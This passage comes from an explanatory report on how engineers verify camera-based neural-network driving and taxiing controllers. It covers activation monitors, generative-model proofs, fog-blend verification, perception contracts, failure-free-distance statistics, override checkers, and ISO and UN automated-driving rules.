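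The recordings may never have contained *a*₁ = 1 together with *a*₂ = 0.2. Suppose they also show that *a*₁ never exceeded *a*₂ + 0.2. The output is then largest when *a*₁ = *a*₂ + 0.2, which gives 0.02(*a*₂ + 0.2) − 0.03*a*₂ = 0.004 − 0.01*a*₂. This is largest at *a*₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.002, a turn with a radius of 500 metres. If the requirement is never to turn right more tightly than a 200-metre radius (0.005), proving it takes both the ranges and this relation.

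Cheng and colleagues also found, with the real network, that separate ranges often allowed too many combinations, so they added the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring activations. Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight. They suspect that the network itself is the main reason.

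### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't cover the layers before the cut. If those layers turn an image of a right bend into the same activations as an image of a straight road, the classifier will also report no bend, because it reads those activations. The proof then doesn't apply to that image, so the network could output anything.

Cheng and colleagues give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. The guarantee's probability can be high even when the classifier misses many right bends. Suppose 5 percent of images show a right bend and the classifier misses a fifth of them. Then γ is 1 percent and the guarantee has a probability of 99 percent, although the proof leaves out a fifth of the right-bend images.

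The choice of cut also limits which requirements engineers can check. A late cut leaves few layers to analyze, but by then the network has discarded much of the information about the scene. When Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier at such a cut to detect vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, so they couldn't prove anything about those vehicles.

The monitor detects unfamiliar activations, so it can miss errors that produce familiar ones. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, its activations may look just like those for an empty road and stay well within the recorded ranges.

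The monitor can also raise false alarms. Suppose the cut has 100 ReLU units and engineers recorded 100,000 independent frames. In more driving of the same kind, each unit has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding its recorded maximum in any given frame. With 100 units, up to one frame in a thousand would set off the monitor. At ten frames a second, that could mean a warning as often as every 100 seconds or so. Widening the ranges would reduce the false alarms, but the proof would have to cover more combinations of activations and might fail.

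### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another way to describe the possible images is to train a second network to produce them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing, a test case often called TaxiNet.

The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. It outputs a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size the steering network expects. Joining the generator to the steering network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, and a range of positions and headings is easy to specify.

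The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause, then used that range to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step. Repeating this for later time steps shows where the aircraft could go. The computation is conservative, so it can fail to prove that a safe cell is safe, but it never classifies an unsafe cell as safe.

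The aircraft was guaranteed to stay on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. If the initial heading error was less than 10 degrees, the aircraft was also guaranteed to be near the centreline within 16 seconds and to remain there.

This steering network estimates position and heading, and a fixed formula converts them into a steering angle, so engineers could also use the error-bound argument. But the generator method doesn't need those estimates, so it would work the same way for a network that outputs only a steering command.

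The guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce, which differ from real camera images in several ways. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The generator also produced faulty images when the latent variables were near their limits, so the researchers restricted their range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed those images from the guarantee.

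Katz and colleagues checked the generator's coverage by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This can reveal that the generator leaves out runway markings, but not that it leaves out a condition, such as rain, that is also missing from the training images.

### Later results with generated images

Computing the reachable states one step at a time loses information, because after each step the verifier keeps a range of positions and a range of headings but not which positions went with which headings. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyzes several steps together to preserve this link. In a taxiing test with cells twice as wide and twice as high, analyzing two steps together proved that the aircraft was safe after 3 seconds, which the step-by-step methods couldn't do.

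That work left 38 percent of the starting states undecided in an emergency-braking test with greyscale images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports settling all of them, either by proving a state safe or by finding that the system fails from it. The method first simulates many starts to find failures, then tries to prove the remaining cases safe by calculating forwards from the start and backwards from a collision. It settled over 80 percent of the states in the colour version, which nobody had verified before.

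For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the usual generator with one trained on images labelled with physical conditions such as lighting. An engineer can therefore name the conditions that a range of latent values represents. The latent variables in Katz and colleagues' generator have no defined meaning, so nobody can say which lighting a value of 0.8 stands for. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee still holds for the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful to real ones.

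### Between clear weather and fog

Ghalan and colleagues did without a learned generator. For each point along a simulated road, they took one image in clear weather and another from exactly the same place in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1

The verifier has to cover every value of one number *s* at each point, rather than the values of thousands of independent pixels. It passes a range of *s* through the network layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. This produces a range that is guaranteed to contain the steering command. The researchers split the range of *s* into 16 shorter ones to keep these bounds tight.

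To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they worked back from the lane. At speed *v*, with a distance *L* between the axles, a constant steering error Δ moves the car sideways in *T* seconds by

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δ / (2*L*)

Their car travels at 8.94 m/s, *L* is 3.005 metres, and *T* is 1.85 seconds. Setting *y* to the available 0.668 metres gives a steering error limit of 0.84 degrees. They compared this limit with the steering error averaged over a whole lap, since an error that soon reverses hardly moves the car sideways.

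The largest of the four steering networks had 101,888 ReLU units, close to the roughly 107,000 in PilotNet. That is large for a verified camera-based driving network, but verification was feasible because the images vary along only one line. None of these studies covers a VLA with billions of parameters.

Excluding clear weather, where the error is zero by definition, the verifier agreed with simulated drives in all six combinations of network and condition on a highway and in four of six on an arterial road. The highway agreement is partly expected, because the researchers chose *T* by looking at when the car began to leave its lane there. The table shows the average steering error in four arterial cases, as a multiple of the limit.

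| Training and condition | Drive at full strength | Error at full strength | Worst error with one *s* for the whole road | Worst error with a different *s* at each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01 | not reported |
| Clear weather only, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87 | not reported |
| All conditions, fog | Stayed in lane | below 1 | below 1 | 1.18 |
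| All conditions, night | Stayed in lane | below 1 | below 1 | 1.21 |

For the network trained only in clear weather, the worst fog was at *s* = 0.41 and the worst low sun at *s* = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases, where ordinary testing would have missed them. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so an excessive error in a 41 percent blend can't explain the failure. Errors to the left and right cancel in the lap average, which may have hidden a large error in one bend. The verifier's result was correct in these two cases, but it didn't show why the car failed.

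A 41 percent blend also differs from thinner fog because it keeps at least 59 percent of the clear image's contrast at every distance, whereas in real fog contrast keeps fading with distance. The researchers plan to drive in the intermediate conditions, which would show whether the predicted failures occur.

For the network trained in all conditions, the verifier allowed the fog to change from one point to the next in the most harmful way. No simulated drive tested such changes, so the failed verifications don't contradict the successful drives.

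### Contracts fitted to data

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and describe how the perception system behaves. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which specify the outputs a perception module may give for each true state of the vehicle and range of conditions. The limits of 0.2 metres and 0.01 radians in the lane-keeping argument are a very simple contract. A more detailed one could allow larger errors at night or far from the lane centre. The safety proof then uses the contract in place of the module.

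*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. An algorithm adjusts the contract using the data and the safety requirement, and determines the states and conditions in which the manoeuvre is safe. It also finds conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

The approach suits an end-to-end network if the contract describes the driving output. For example, an engineer could record PilotNet's commands for many images taken with the car 0.3 to 0.4 metres right of centre, and use the range of those commands as the contract for that offset. Proving that the car stays in its lane for every command in the range doesn't require knowing what the layers represent.

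The weak point is that engineers can check only on samples whether the network obeys the contract. If they test 300 independent images and find no violation, they can be 95 percent confident that violations occur in at most 1 percent of such images. At ten frames a second, that could still mean a violation every 10 seconds on average.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses contracts while the vehicle is moving. The system works out which true states are consistent with the current observation and acts on the riskiest of them. For instance, if the car could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 metres right of centre, the system would steer as if the car were at 0.6.

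### Counting failure-free kilometres

Statistical testing treats the vehicle as a whole and needs no interface. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving *D* kilometres without one is e^(−λ*D*). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, this probability has to be at most 0.05, so

*D* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The 2020 PilotNet averaged roughly one takeover per 500 kilometres on highways. To support a claim of at most that rate, a tester would need to drive about 1,500 kilometres without a takeover.

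Deaths are far rarer. Ghalan and colleagues cite one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres on interstate highways. Showing that a network matches that rate would require about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident, or 20 years of driving by 1,000 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year.

A car with half the human rate of fatal accidents would probably still fail this test, because it would have a 78 percent chance of at least one fatal accident in 2 billion kilometres. Ghalan and colleagues also cite 6.62 billion kilometres as the distance needed to demonstrate an improvement. Human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average over that distance, so an automated fleet could have up to four and still be significantly better at the usual 5 percent level.

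Retraining complicates this further, because the distance driven so far was evidence about the old weights. Training on one scene can change the network's output in others, so a manufacturer who argues that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged needs evidence for that.

Simulation can supply many more kilometres of driving and concentrate on dangerous scenes. The result then depends on how well the simulator reproduces those scenes and on estimates of how often they occur on real roads. The statistical formula does not account for errors in either.

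### A checker that can override the network

A separate checker can restore an interface without changing the network. It receives the planned trajectory and uses its own sensors to decide whether the car may follow it. If not, the checker brakes or switches to another planner, as the evaluator in NVIDIA's two-system car does.

Suppose a checker uses radar to measure the distance to a stationary obstacle ahead. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres, and allowing for a radar error of up to 1 metre brings the total to about 38 metres. As long as the checker brakes before the measured distance falls below 38 metres, the car stops in time. The engineer can use the error-bound argument again here because the checker's input is a distance in metres.

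The guarantee depends on the radar detecting the obstacle, and it covers only requirements that someone can write as a rule. It's easy to write a rule for the minimum stopping distance, but hard to write one for when the car should give way to a hesitant cyclist.

False alarms limit how strict the rule can be. Suppose the checker catches a dangerous plan that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, but also brakes needlessly once in 10,000 kilometres. Ten of every 11 interventions would then be mistakes, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

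In principle, using two systems makes the statistical problem much easier. Suppose each system fails in one dangerous scene out of 10,000. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 scenes per system. If the failures are independent, both systems fail at the same time in only one scene out of 100 million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300 million scenes.

But the same heavy rain or unusual obstacle may cause both systems to fail, and testing each one alone can't show how often that happens. If the checker fails in 10 percent of the scenes in which the network fails, both fail in one scene out of 100,000, a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures.

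### What the standards cover

Ghalan and colleagues list four standards that a manufacturer might apply to a self-driving car. They say one of these, ISO 26262 (2018), assigns safety requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list. This suits a camera or brake, but the standard needs adapting for machine learning. PilotNet's convolutional and fully connected layers would be hard to treat as such components, because nobody can say what the convolutional layers should output.

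ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a network missing a pedestrian while every chip works as intended. Engineers can look for such hazards in the behaviour of the whole car, for instance by testing it in low sun, so this part of verification doesn't require perception and control layers to be separable.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components, and UL 4600 (2023) covers autonomous products as a whole. A manufacturer could presumably treat an entire end-to-end network as one AI component and define requirements for its trajectory. But Ghalan and colleagues see a difficulty with all four standards, because the standards depend on someone being able to list what might go wrong, and this is hardest to do for the best-performing end-to-end networks.

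### The UN rules for automated driving

The United Nations has prepared two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries can incorporate into their own law. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft global regulation. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June.

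WAM expected them to enter into force in about a month. But according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the type-approval regulation, draft No. 185, counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It is therefore still a draft as of October 2026, and countries can object until late January 2027.

Both sets of rules centre on a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority reviews the case, but the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. On GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a report of the forum's March meeting likewise describes the drafts as relying more on safety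 management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

These requirements apply to the driving system as a whole, so they don't appear to demand a boundary between perception and planning. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and doesn't favour any one way of making the comparison. The manufacturer of an end-to-end system could offer closed-loop tests, road data and an independent checker as evidence, and the manufacturer of a modular system could also offer the error-bound argument.

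The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also supplement performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documentation that the whole system is free of unreasonable risk.

Even if evidence about the whole system is acceptable, producing it isn't easy. WAM reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment from June, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools and to describe how the system responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or use of diverse systems.

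According to Inside Global Tech, these rules don't cover lower-level driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. If a network like PilotNet were used only to help a human driver stay in lane, it would come under other regulations.
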